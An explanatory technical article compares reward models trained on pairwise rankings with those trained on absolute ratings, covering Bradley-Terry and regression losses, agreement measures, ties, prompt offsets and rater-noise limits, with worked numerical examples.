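# Reward Models Trained on Rankings and on Ratings: How Well Each Matches Human Scores

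## What do reward models learn from, and how do ranking and rating differ?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates the response's quality. The prompt is the text a person gives a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the response is the text the model writes back. People can judge only a small share of these responses, so developers collect human judgments on a sample and train a reward model to predict how people would judge the rest.

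A reward model's scores have four main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. When a user asks a question, a system can sample several responses and return the one with the highest score. Developers also use scores to filter bad examples out of training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) organise their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, around these three uses. The fourth is evaluating finished models, where reward models overlap with older research on automatic quality metrics. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) counted citations and found that fewer than one in ten crossed between the two fields, although researchers in both build models that score generated text.

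Like a reward model, an LLM judge evaluates answers, but its output is a rating or preference written in words or digits. Developers make one by prompting a language model or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a well-known judge prompt, which contains a user's question and two answers, with instructions to explain briefly and then declare A the winner, B the winner, or a tie.

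Some designs fall between a reward model and an LLM judge. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a language model that predicts "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, a response and a principle that the response should satisfy. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No", so a model that assigns a probability of 90% to "Yes" and 10% to "No" returns ln 9, about 2.2. Computing the reward takes as much computation as generating one token (a word or piece of a word). A version that generates written reasoning first is roughly a hundred times slower.

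### Two kinds of label for the same pair

Human judgments come in two forms, rankings and ratings, and one pair of answers can show both. This example comes from the annotation guidelines that *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides with a dataset from the chip company Nvidia. The prompt gives a short paragraph about a song by the band Rudimental and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No", and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph."

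An annotator who compares the two answers records only which is better, for instance "No", while one who rates them gives each a number. On the HelpSteer2 scale for helpfulness, 4 means extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request, 3 mostly helpful with some room for improvement, 2 partially helpful but off the overall goal, 1 borderline unhelpful, and 0 not useful at all. The guidelines give "No" a 4 and the longer answer a 3.

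Different ratings for two responses imply which one is better and also record how good each one is. A comparison doesn't record how good they are, so "the first is better" fits a pair rated 4 and 3 as well as a pair rated 1 and 0. But a comparison can capture small differences that ratings miss, because a five-point scale is coarse and two responses can share a rating without being equally good. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) measured this using responses that annotators had both rated and compared. The direction and strength of the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings, yet among pairs with identical ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time.

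Ratings and rankings overlap somewhat in the information they record. In HelpSteer2, each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so a response's rating partly reflects the other response. Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement to make the ratings better calibrated. Comparisons can also record how much better one response is. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, or marked that neither response was valid. The plain ranking loss does not use the strength of the preference, but variants of it do.

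HelpSteer2 is also a multi-dimensional annotation scheme, in which people rate each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Both answers about the song get 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence. The longer one gets 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, while the shorter one gets 0 for both. These ratings show where the answers differ, which a choice between them would not.

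### Learning from comparisons

A ranking-trained model is a reward model that learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Its training usually rests on a formula for contests, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every contestant a positive strength and sets A's chance of beating B equal to A's share of their combined strength. Lambert writes each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing through by A's strength then gives

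P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns a gap of zero into one half. In a reward model the contestants are responses and the network supplies the scores. Training looks for the network parameters that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

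loss = −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose a reward model gives "No" a score of 1.2 and the longer answer 0.2, and the annotator chose "No". The scores differ by 1.0, so the predicted probability of that choice is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If the annotator had chosen the longer answer, the predicted probability would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313. If the two scores had been equal, the loss would have been 0.693 for either choice.

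A training step lowers the loss by raising the chosen score and lowering the rejected score. The derivative of the loss is sigmoid(1.0) − 1, or −0.269, with respect to the chosen score and +0.269 with respect to the rejected score, and gradient descent moves each score against its derivative. If the scores could be adjusted directly, a step of size 1 would take them to 1.469 and −0.069, widen the gap to 1.538 and cut the loss to 0.195. Their sum would stay at 1.4 because the two changes are equal and opposite. A prompt offset, meaning a constant added to the scores of all responses to one prompt, therefore does not change the loss.

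The push weakens as the gap widens but never reaches zero. At a gap of 5, the derivative is still about 0.007. If annotators always order a pair the same way, widening the gap keeps lowering the loss, so how large the scores get depends on details such as when training stops.

A reward model computes every response's score from the same parameters, and this affects how strongly each pair counts in training. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update depends on the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. A correct program and a near-copy with one fatal error have similar representations, so the pair produces a weak correction even when the model ranks it wrongly. On RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of response pairs with known winners, reasoning problems produced the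 smallest updates on average. Rescaling each pair's loss to offset the distance brought gains of over 5% on those problems. The unscaled loss therefore has trouble with some of the fine distinctions that make comparisons attractive as labels.

### Learning from ratings

A rating-trained model is a reward model that learns to predict the absolute rating a person gave a single response. It usually minimises the regression loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted score and the human rating. If people rated two responses 4 and 2, and the model predicts 3.5 and 2.5, the errors are −0.5 and +0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.25. A training step raises the first prediction towards 4 and lowers the second towards 2, and the correction is zero once a prediction equals its rating. Each response has its own target, so the first would receive the same correction if the second were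 missing or belonged to a different prompt.

The table shows both losses for several sets of predictions about this pair. For the Bradley-Terry column, we assume that the annotator preferred the response rated 4.

| Scores for the two responses | Gap | Bradley-Terry loss | Mean squared error against ratings of 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 and 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.25 |
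| 1.2 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 5.54 |
| 7.0 and −1.0 | 8.0 | 0.0003 | 9.00 |
| 2.9 and 3.1 | −0.2 | 0.798 | 1.21 |

The scores 3.5 and 2.5 have the same Bradley-Terry loss as 1.2 and 0.2, but their squared errors differ by a factor of more than twenty. The pair with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss in the table is 7 and −1, both outside the rating scale, rather than the exact human ratings. The regression loss can favor predictions that put the responses in the wrong order. Predictions of 2.9 and 3.1 rank the worse response higher, yet they have a much smaller squared error than 1.2 and 0.2, which rank the responses correctly. A model that predicts scores near the middle of the scale can therefore have a fairly low squared error while failing to tell good responses from bad.

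### One architecture, with one output or several

The two kinds of reward model usually have the same structure, so they differ in their labels and loss. At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this last layer with a linear layer that takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, typically at the end of the response, adds a constant and returns one number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used this type of design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents it as standard, for models from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

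The Bradley-Terry loss never adjusts the added constant, because the constant is part of both scores in a pair and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The regression loss adjusts it until the average prediction matches the average rating in the training data, which is about 2.9 for helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

The linear layer can also have several outputs, called attribute heads, which developers train to predict one rated quality each. Wang and colleagues gave their HelpSteer2 models five heads, one for each quality, and trained them with the regression loss. Most uses still need a single number. To train language models, they computed it as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, choosing the weights that best separated better from worse responses to RewardBench prompts. If the heads predicted the human ratings of the song answers perfectly, "No" would score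 7.6 and the longer answer 6.95.

The five heads give partly overlapping information. In HelpSteer2 the helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.94, so a head for one adds little to a head for the other. Verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.06. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate verbosity head helps a model distinguish length from quality, while a model trained only on binary choices may learn to reward length. This is plausible, but later evidence gives little support for the idea that extra heads improve ranking. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, a regression model with only a helpfulness head scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and a model with all five heads scored 92.4. The stronger reason to have several heads is that they provide scores for several qualities.

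### Where the two methods came from

The ranking approach began in statistics. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who called the scores "playing strengths", and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Researchers then applied it in sports, psychology and the study of voting, where each player or object on a fixed list has its own score. A reward model instead computes each score from the text, so it can score responses that nobody has compared.

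According to Gehrmann, reinforcement learning from human feedback started in 2017 with games and robotics. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made it work for text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used its scores to train a summariser. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so they shifted the scores to make the human-written summaries average 0. Two years later, InstructGPT extended the method to general instructions.

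Reward models have also been trained on ratings. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected both five-point ratings and pairwise choices for 800 machine translations and trained a reward model on each. The regression model trained on standardised ratings agreed better with an automatic measure of translation error than the model trained on pairwise choices. The experiment and its networks were small, but the result shows that even early on, ranking was not clearly better. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) described a summariser whose reward function was learned from only 2,500 human ratings.

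Comparisons still dominated early work on chatbots until *HelpSteer* (2023) brought ratings back with a dataset of responses rated on five attributes. One argument for ratings was that they take less labour, since four responses to a prompt need four ratings but make six pairs, and nine responses make thirty-six. This overstates the saving when annotators rank a whole set at once, as they did for InstructGPT with four to nine responses at a time, because a single ranking orders every pair in the set. HelpSteer2 followed in 2024, and that June Nvidia's largest model trained on it beat models trained on rankings to take first place on RewardBench, which tests how well models rank responses.

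The mathematics links good scoring to good ranking, but it does not show that a good ranker also gives good scores. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error of individual scores also reduces an upper bound on the error in pairwise preferences. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds one quarter, so an error in the gap between two scores shifts the predicted probability by at most a quarter of that error. For example, if the ratings are 4 and 2 and the predictions are 3.5 and 2.5, the gap is off by 1. The probability is 0.881 from the ratings and 0.731 from the predictions, a difference of 0.150 against a limit of 0.25.

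This guarantee concerns only probabilities, so two responses of nearly equal quality can still be ranked in the wrong order. It also assumes that people's choices follow from their ratings through the Bradley-Terry formula. The many consistent preferences between equally rated responses show that this assumption is only roughly true.

Ranking accuracy places no similar bound on scoring error, because a model can order every pair correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. Ranking-trained models may still produce scores that track human ratings, since they start from the same language models as rating-trained ones and must fit responses to thousands of prompts with one set of parameters. The ranking loss does not require this, and only a comparison with human ratings can show how often it happens.

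## How is agreement with human ratings measured?

Researchers have the reward model score responses that people have already rated, then calculate how well the model's scores match the human ratings. The result depends on which statistic they use and which responses they group into one calculation. Depending on these choices, the same scores can give a correlation of 1 or a negative correlation.

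### What each measure counts

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the response people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. The measure suits a model trained on rankings because it tests the kind of comparison the model learned from, but it doesn't account for how far apart the two scores are.

Kendall's correlation, written τ (tau), uses the same pairs but ranges from −1 to 1. A pair is concordant if the model and the people put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Without ties, τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. This equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a τ of 0.5.

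Pearson's correlation, r, works with the numbers themselves. For scores x and ratings y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. It doesn't change if you add a constant to every score or multiply every score by the same positive number. Spearman's correlation, ρ (rho), replaces each number with its rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Kendall's correlation also depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale changes neither Spearman's nor Kendall's as long as the order stays the same.

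Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's score and the human rating. Unlike the other measures, it requires a 4 from the model to mean the same as a 4 from a human, so researchers must first convert a ranking-trained model's scores to the rating scale, for instance by fitting a line.

The table shows these measures for four responses that people rated 1, 2, 3 and 4. Pairs with equal model scores count as half right.

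| Model scores | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall | Spearman | Pearson | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13, 14 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 20 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 50% | undefined | undefined | undefined | 1 |

The last model gives every response the same score and still has a lower absolute error than the two models that order every response correctly. In the second row, one extreme score lowers Pearson's correlation even though the order is perfect. An extreme value can also raise it. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) added a single distant point to a noisy set of scores, and Pearson's correlation rose to 0.99 while Kendall's was 0.82.

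### Ties

People who rate on a short scale often give two responses the same number. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) reports that the average proportion of ties in its human ratings was 0.557. A reward model returns a decimal number and almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so measuring agreement requires deciding how to count human ties.

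Deutsch and colleagues, who study metrics for machine translation, show with a small example how much this matters. Suppose people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which reproduces every tie and swaps only the last two. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets the last two right but invents differences among the four equal translations. Of the fifteen pairs, the first metric handles fourteen correctly and the second nine. Yet τ_b, a common version of Kendall's correlation, is 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Its formula is

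τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)),

where C and D count concordant and discordant pairs, T_h counts pairs tied only in the human scores, and T_m counts pairs tied only in the metric's scores. Pairs tied in both appear nowhere, so a metric earns nothing for predicting a tie correctly.

Their alternative is a pairwise accuracy that counts correctly predicted ties as correct, which gives 93% and 60% in the example. To avoid penalising metrics that return decimals, they add tie calibration, which counts score differences below a threshold as ties and chooses the threshold that maximises accuracy. The choice of measure changed some metrics' rankings considerably. Among 18 entries scoring English–German translations, a metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score came first under τ_b, fifteenth under an older variant that treats every tie in the metric's scores as an error, and sixth under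 the new accuracy.

Ties can also remove data from the calculation. If a metric gives all translations of one sentence the same score, the correlation for that sentence is undefined, and researchers usually leave it out of the average. MaTESe, a metric that produces many ties, had an average τ_b of 0.281 over 773 sentences, while Metric-X had 0.270 over 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X had 0.296.

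Whether a model should get credit for predicting ties depends on what the ties mean. In the translation data, experts counted errors, and many tied translations had no errors. Two responses that both received a 3 on a five-point scale are weaker evidence of equal quality. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators often preferred one of two equally rated responses, so leaving out tied pairs is reasonable for ratings of that kind.

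### Within a prompt, across prompts and between systems

Suppose three systems each answer the same three prompts, which gives nine responses. A researcher can correlate the reward model's scores with the human ratings separately for each prompt and average the results, which measures within-prompt agreement. Correlating the scores and ratings of all nine responses together gives the pooled correlation. The researcher can also average each system's scores and ratings over the prompts, then correlate the three pairs of averages, which measures agreement between systems.

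In the table below, the three numbers in each prompt's row belong to systems A, B and C. The reward model orders the responses to every prompt correctly, but it adds 4 to its scores for the first prompt, 0 for the second and −4 for the third. The Bradley-Terry loss does not penalise such prompt offsets.

| Responses compared | Human ratings | Model scores | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson | Mean absolute error |
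|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 | 100% | 1 | 4 |
| All nine, pooled | as above | as above | 35% | −0.45 | 2.67 |
| Averages of A, B and C | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| System A on prompts 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 2, −1 | 0% | −1 | 2.67 |

The model ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly. It even gets the average rating of every system exactly right, because the offsets cancel when every system answers every prompt. But the pooled correlation is negative. Spearman's coefficient and τ_b over the nine responses are also negative, at −0.44 and −0.27. This happens because the model gives its highest scores on the prompt where people gave their lowest ratings, as the final row shows.

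Pearson's pooled correlation splits exactly into a part from prompt averages and a part from differences within prompts:

r_pooled = √(B_h × B_m) × r_between + √(W_h × W_m) × r_within.

B_h is the share of the variance in human ratings that lies between prompts, and W_h is the share within prompts. B_m and W_m are the same shares for the model's scores. r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation of the deviations from those averages. In the example, half of the human variance and 90% of the model's variance lie between prompts, so the formula gives √(0.5 × 0.9) × (−1) + √(0.5 × 0.1) × 1 = −0.67 + 0.22 = −0.45.

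Papers use different names for these levels. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) calls the within-prompt version "sample-level" and the pooled version "summary-level". Deutsch and colleagues call the within-prompt version "group-by-item". Other researchers use "item-level" for a correlation across prompts within one system, as in the table's last row.

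*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests how much the choice of correlation measure matters. (NLG stands for natural language generation, and meta-evaluation means evaluating the metrics.) It combines four ways of grouping responses with the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients to get twelve measures, and uses each one to rank 32 automatic metrics against human ratings from six datasets. Different measures ranked the metrics differently, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when only the coefficient did.

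The correlation also depends heavily on whether it is computed between systems or across the responses of a single system. For GPT-4-Turbo as an LLM judge, Gao and colleagues estimate an average correlation of 0.92 between systems but only 0.35 within a single system. Averaging over many prompts cancels much of the error in individual scores, so a judge's scores can separate good systems from bad ones even when they are unreliable for any one response.

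To test which measure ranks metrics most consistently, Gao and colleagues split the prompts in half at random 1,000 times, ranked the metrics on each half and compared the two rankings. Pooled Pearson correlation was the most consistent, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.77 between the halves. The figure was only 0.49 for the between-system measures with Spearman or Kendall, partly because the datasets contain only 5 to 16 systems. Pooled Pearson was also best at distinguishing between metrics in significance tests. This is a good reason to report it, but not to report it alone, since a stable measure can still measure the wrong thing. With thousands of prompts like the three in the table, the pooled correlation would stay at −0.45 even though the model picked the best response every time.

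### A moderate pooled correlation with poor selection

A pooled correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a model's choices look better than they are. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports an example from an experiment with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Llama models produced four responses to each prompt. GPT-5, as the LLM judge, scored each response from 0 to 100, and the system picked the highest-scoring one.

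Landesberg measured success as recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks).

For example, if four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick averages 0.74. A judge with 21% recovery would average about 0.78 on such prompts, far below the best response's 0.90.

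The judge's pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but its recovery was only 21.0%, and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's, leaving 19% and 26% within prompts. The formula above therefore multiplies the within-prompt correlation by √(0.19 × 0.26), or 0.22, so it contributes only about 0.06 to the pooled 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help choose among answers to one prompt.

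The judge also used only about twenty distinct scores, and 67% of the response pairs within a prompt tied. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which response was better raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, which suggests that much of the loss came from coarse scores rather than a failure to distinguish the responses. A reward model that returns decimals would avoid most of these ties, but a high pooled correlation could still occur alongside weak agreement within prompts.

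The pooled correlation can easily rise without any improvement in the judge. It rose from 0.47 to 0.82 when Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, because bad responses are easy to spot. Landesberg also rescaled the scores of five judges to fit the reference scores better while keeping their order. This raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

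The five judges differed widely in quality, but the pooled correlation exceeded the within-prompt correlation for all of them. The best, GPT-5.2, had a pooled correlation of 0.87, a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%. The experiment is limited as evidence about people because its reference scores came from an earlier evaluation pipeline, and the paper does not establish that they are human ratings. The arithmetic applies to any reference scores, but the 81% figure may not hold for human data.

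### Schemes that rate several qualities

Multi-dimensional annotation schemes give each response several human ratings instead of the single rating considered so far, and four of them recur in research on reward models.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A summary is coherent if its sentences form an organised whole, consistent if the article supports every statement in it, fluent if each sentence is well written, and relevant if it selects the important content. HANNA is a comparable dataset for stories. *HelpSteer*, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, contains paid contractors' ratings of chatbot responses, 37,120 of them according to *ORBIT* (2026).

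In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, a language model, score four responses to each prompt at once and explain its scores. High agreement with these ratings therefore means agreement with GPT-4, not directly with people. GPT-4's scores do overlap with people's preferences, since a reward model trained only on them chose the response people preferred in 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human preference datasets.

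| Scheme | Texts | Rated qualities | Raters and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance | 3 experts and 5 crowd workers, 1–5 |
| HelpSteer | 37,120 chatbot responses | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Contractors, 0–4 |
| UltraFeedback | 255,864 responses to 63,967 prompts | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4, 1–5 |
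| HANNA | Stories by 6 systems for 60 prompts, in the version Gao and colleagues used | Coherence, complexity, empathy, engagement, relevance, surprise | People, 1–5 |

If a reward model has a separate head for each quality, researchers can compare each head's scores with human ratings of that quality. If the model gives only a single score, they usually correlate it with the ratings for each quality in turn and often report the average. The separate correlations can differ widely. Fabbri and colleagues found that ROUGE-3, a metric that counts three-word sequences shared with a reference summary, had a system-level Kendall correlation of 0.71 with consistency and only 0.22 with coherence.

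We can also combine the ratings into one target and compare the reward model's score with that. Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspects to train their reward model. The measured agreement then depends on the weights chosen for the ratings.

No single score can match several different qualities perfectly. On SummEval, Lawrence and colleagues found that human ratings of coherence correlated at 0.79 with relevance but only 0.20 with fluency. If their six correlations between qualities are treated as Pearson correlations, a single score can have an average correlation of at most 0.74 with the four ratings. The sum of the four standardised ratings reaches this limit, which is the square root of the sum of all entries in the correlation table, divided by four (√8.83 / 4). That score would correlate at 0.84 with relevance and 0.60 with fluency, even though it is calculated directly from the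 human ratings.

The limit is tighter when the qualities are less correlated. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that helpfulness correlates at 0.50 with coherence and 0.18 with complexity. A reward model that predicted helpfulness perfectly would have the same correlations with those two ratings. Its low correlation with complexity would not be a fault in the model, but averaging that correlation with the others would make a good model look mediocre.

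### Ranking errors and rating errors on the same data

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains short philosophical texts that defend a position, along with 951 critiques of them. Expert raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how important the attacked point is to the position, and strength is how successfully the critique attacks it. The others are correctness, clarity, dead weight (irrelevant material), focus on a single issue, and an overall rating.

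Cooper and colleagues' ranking-based measure compares pairs of critiques of the same position. If the model orders two critiques as the human did, the loss is zero. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the two human ratings. If it scores them equally, the loss is half that difference. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02, which makes sense because such a small difference may be noise. The measure averages the losses over each position's pairs, then over positions. Prompt offsets don't affect the measure, and it can't be computed for a position with only one critique.

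The rating-based measure adds up absolute errors:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue,

where each name stands for the absolute difference between the model's value and the human's. Centrality and strength enter only as a product because raters often can't say whether a critique makes a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. If the human rated clarity below 0.5, the loss uses only the overall and clarity ratings, half each, since a rater who can't tell what a critique means can't judge its strength either.

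One example from the dataset shows how much the two measures can differ. A text claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is wrong because the premise only reports a belief. Cooper rated this critique 0 overall, 0 for strength and 0 for correctness, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Their other ratings agreed. The three differences add 0.45, 0.18 and 0.10 to the rating loss, for a total of 0.73 out of a possible 1. A better critique of the same text places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, and Cooper rated it 1. If the model gave that critique 0.95, its ranking loss on the pair would be zero.

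The measures also rank models differently. GPT-5 came first on both, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking error than GPT-5 nano (0.118 against 0.152) and a higher rating error (0.375 against 0.312).

Cooper and colleagues chose absolute rather than squared error partly because a model can lower its squared error by giving cautious answers. Suppose every human rating is 0 or 1 and a model is right 80% of the time. Answering 0 or 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.20, while answering 0.17 or 0.83 gives 0.16, even though the model's judgment is no better. Only a few of the strongest models they tested had a lower squared error on the overall rating than always guessing the dataset's average. Absolute error still depends on how leniently a model scores in general, so they suggest adjusting models' scores to a similar spread before some comparisons.

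### The limit set by rater noise

Human ratings contain errors, which limit how well any model can agree with them. If each rating is the sum of true quality and random error, the reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. A model whose scores matched the true quality of every response would then correlate with the ratings at the square root of their reliability, and no model could be expected to do better.

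*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) reports how closely human raters agreed with each other on chatbot responses and summaries. Three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 texts on six qualities. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), averaged 0.28 over the six qualities and reached 0.47 for helpfulness and for completeness.

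If we treat alpha as the reliability of one person's rating, the highest correlation we can expect with a single annotator's helpfulness ratings is √0.47, or 0.69. Averaging three annotators raises the reliability to 3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47), or 0.73, and the limit to 0.85. At an alpha of 0.28, the limits are 0.53 for one annotator and 0.73 for three. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be close to the limit for one annotator at an alpha of 0.28, but well below the limit for three annotators at an alpha of 0.47.

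Careful raters can still have a low alpha. In this dataset, all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most of the responses were good, so the ratings varied little and a few disagreements were enough to lower alpha. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that LLM judges correlated better with people on the qualities where people agreed more with each other. They interpret this as a sign that some qualities are hard for both people and models to judge, though noise in the ratings would produce the same pattern.

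Averaging ratings can't remove disagreement between groups of raters. In SummEval, the crowd workers had an alpha of 0.49 and the experts 0.41 in their first round, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation close to zero, so no model could match both. The crowd workers' ratings were similar across all four qualities, which suggests that they reflected a general impression of the summary. The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 in a second round, when they rechecked large disagreements and could see each other's scores, so some of the gain may come from conformity. The four qualities are also hard to rate consistently. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports agreement of about zero in earlier experiments with the same four, and its annotators rated only coherence and consistency.

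Scoring a second person as if they were a model is a more direct way to find the limit. On 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model tested. Some of the human disagreement was avoidable. On a separate set of 52 critiques, Cooper's first ratings differed by 0.123 from the average that the raters reached after hours of discussion, and by 0.077 after Cooper double-checked them.

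## Why can a model that ranks well correlate poorly with human scores?

Noise in human ratings lowers every model's correlation with them. A ranking-trained model's correlation can fall well below the limit set by this noise. Some of the causes come from training on comparisons, and others would affect a rating-trained model just as much. Prompt offsets can make the correlation pooled across prompts negative, while uneven spacing between the scores of correctly ordered responses can only weaken it.

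### Prompt offsets

Let r(x, y) be the score that a reward model gives to response y to prompt x. Choose any number c(x) for each prompt and add it to all of that prompt's scores. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the new gap is

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻),

which is the old gap. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on nothing else, so it stays the same on every pair and on the whole dataset, whatever values c takes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this proof and concludes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. Pairwise accuracy stays the same too, so the usual test of a ranking-trained model can't reveal its offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, add that the constant need not depend on the prompt alone. Anything that all the responses to a prompt have in common, such as their language,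 cancels in the same way.

The regression loss does change with an offset. Suppose people rated n responses to one prompt. Let e_j be the error on response j, meaning its score minus its human rating, and let ē be the average error, which equals the mean score minus the mean rating. Then

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē².

This follows from writing each error as (e_j − ē) + ē and squaring it. The cross terms, 2ē(e_j − ē), add up to zero because deviations from an average always do. The first term on the right is the within-prompt error, which depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The second, ē², is the squared gap between the mean score and the mean rating. Adding c to every score doesn't change the within-prompt error, but it changes ē² to (ē + c)², which is zero only when c = −ē.

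For the two responses rated 4 and 2 in the first section, scores of 1.2 and 0.2 had a mean squared error of 5.54. Within-prompt error contributes 0.25 of this, and the other 5.29 arises because the mean score is 2.3 too low. Scores of 3.5 and 2.5 have the same within-prompt error and the correct mean, so their mean squared error is 0.25. The Bradley-Terry loss used in ranking training has no ē² term, so it is the same for both sets of scores.

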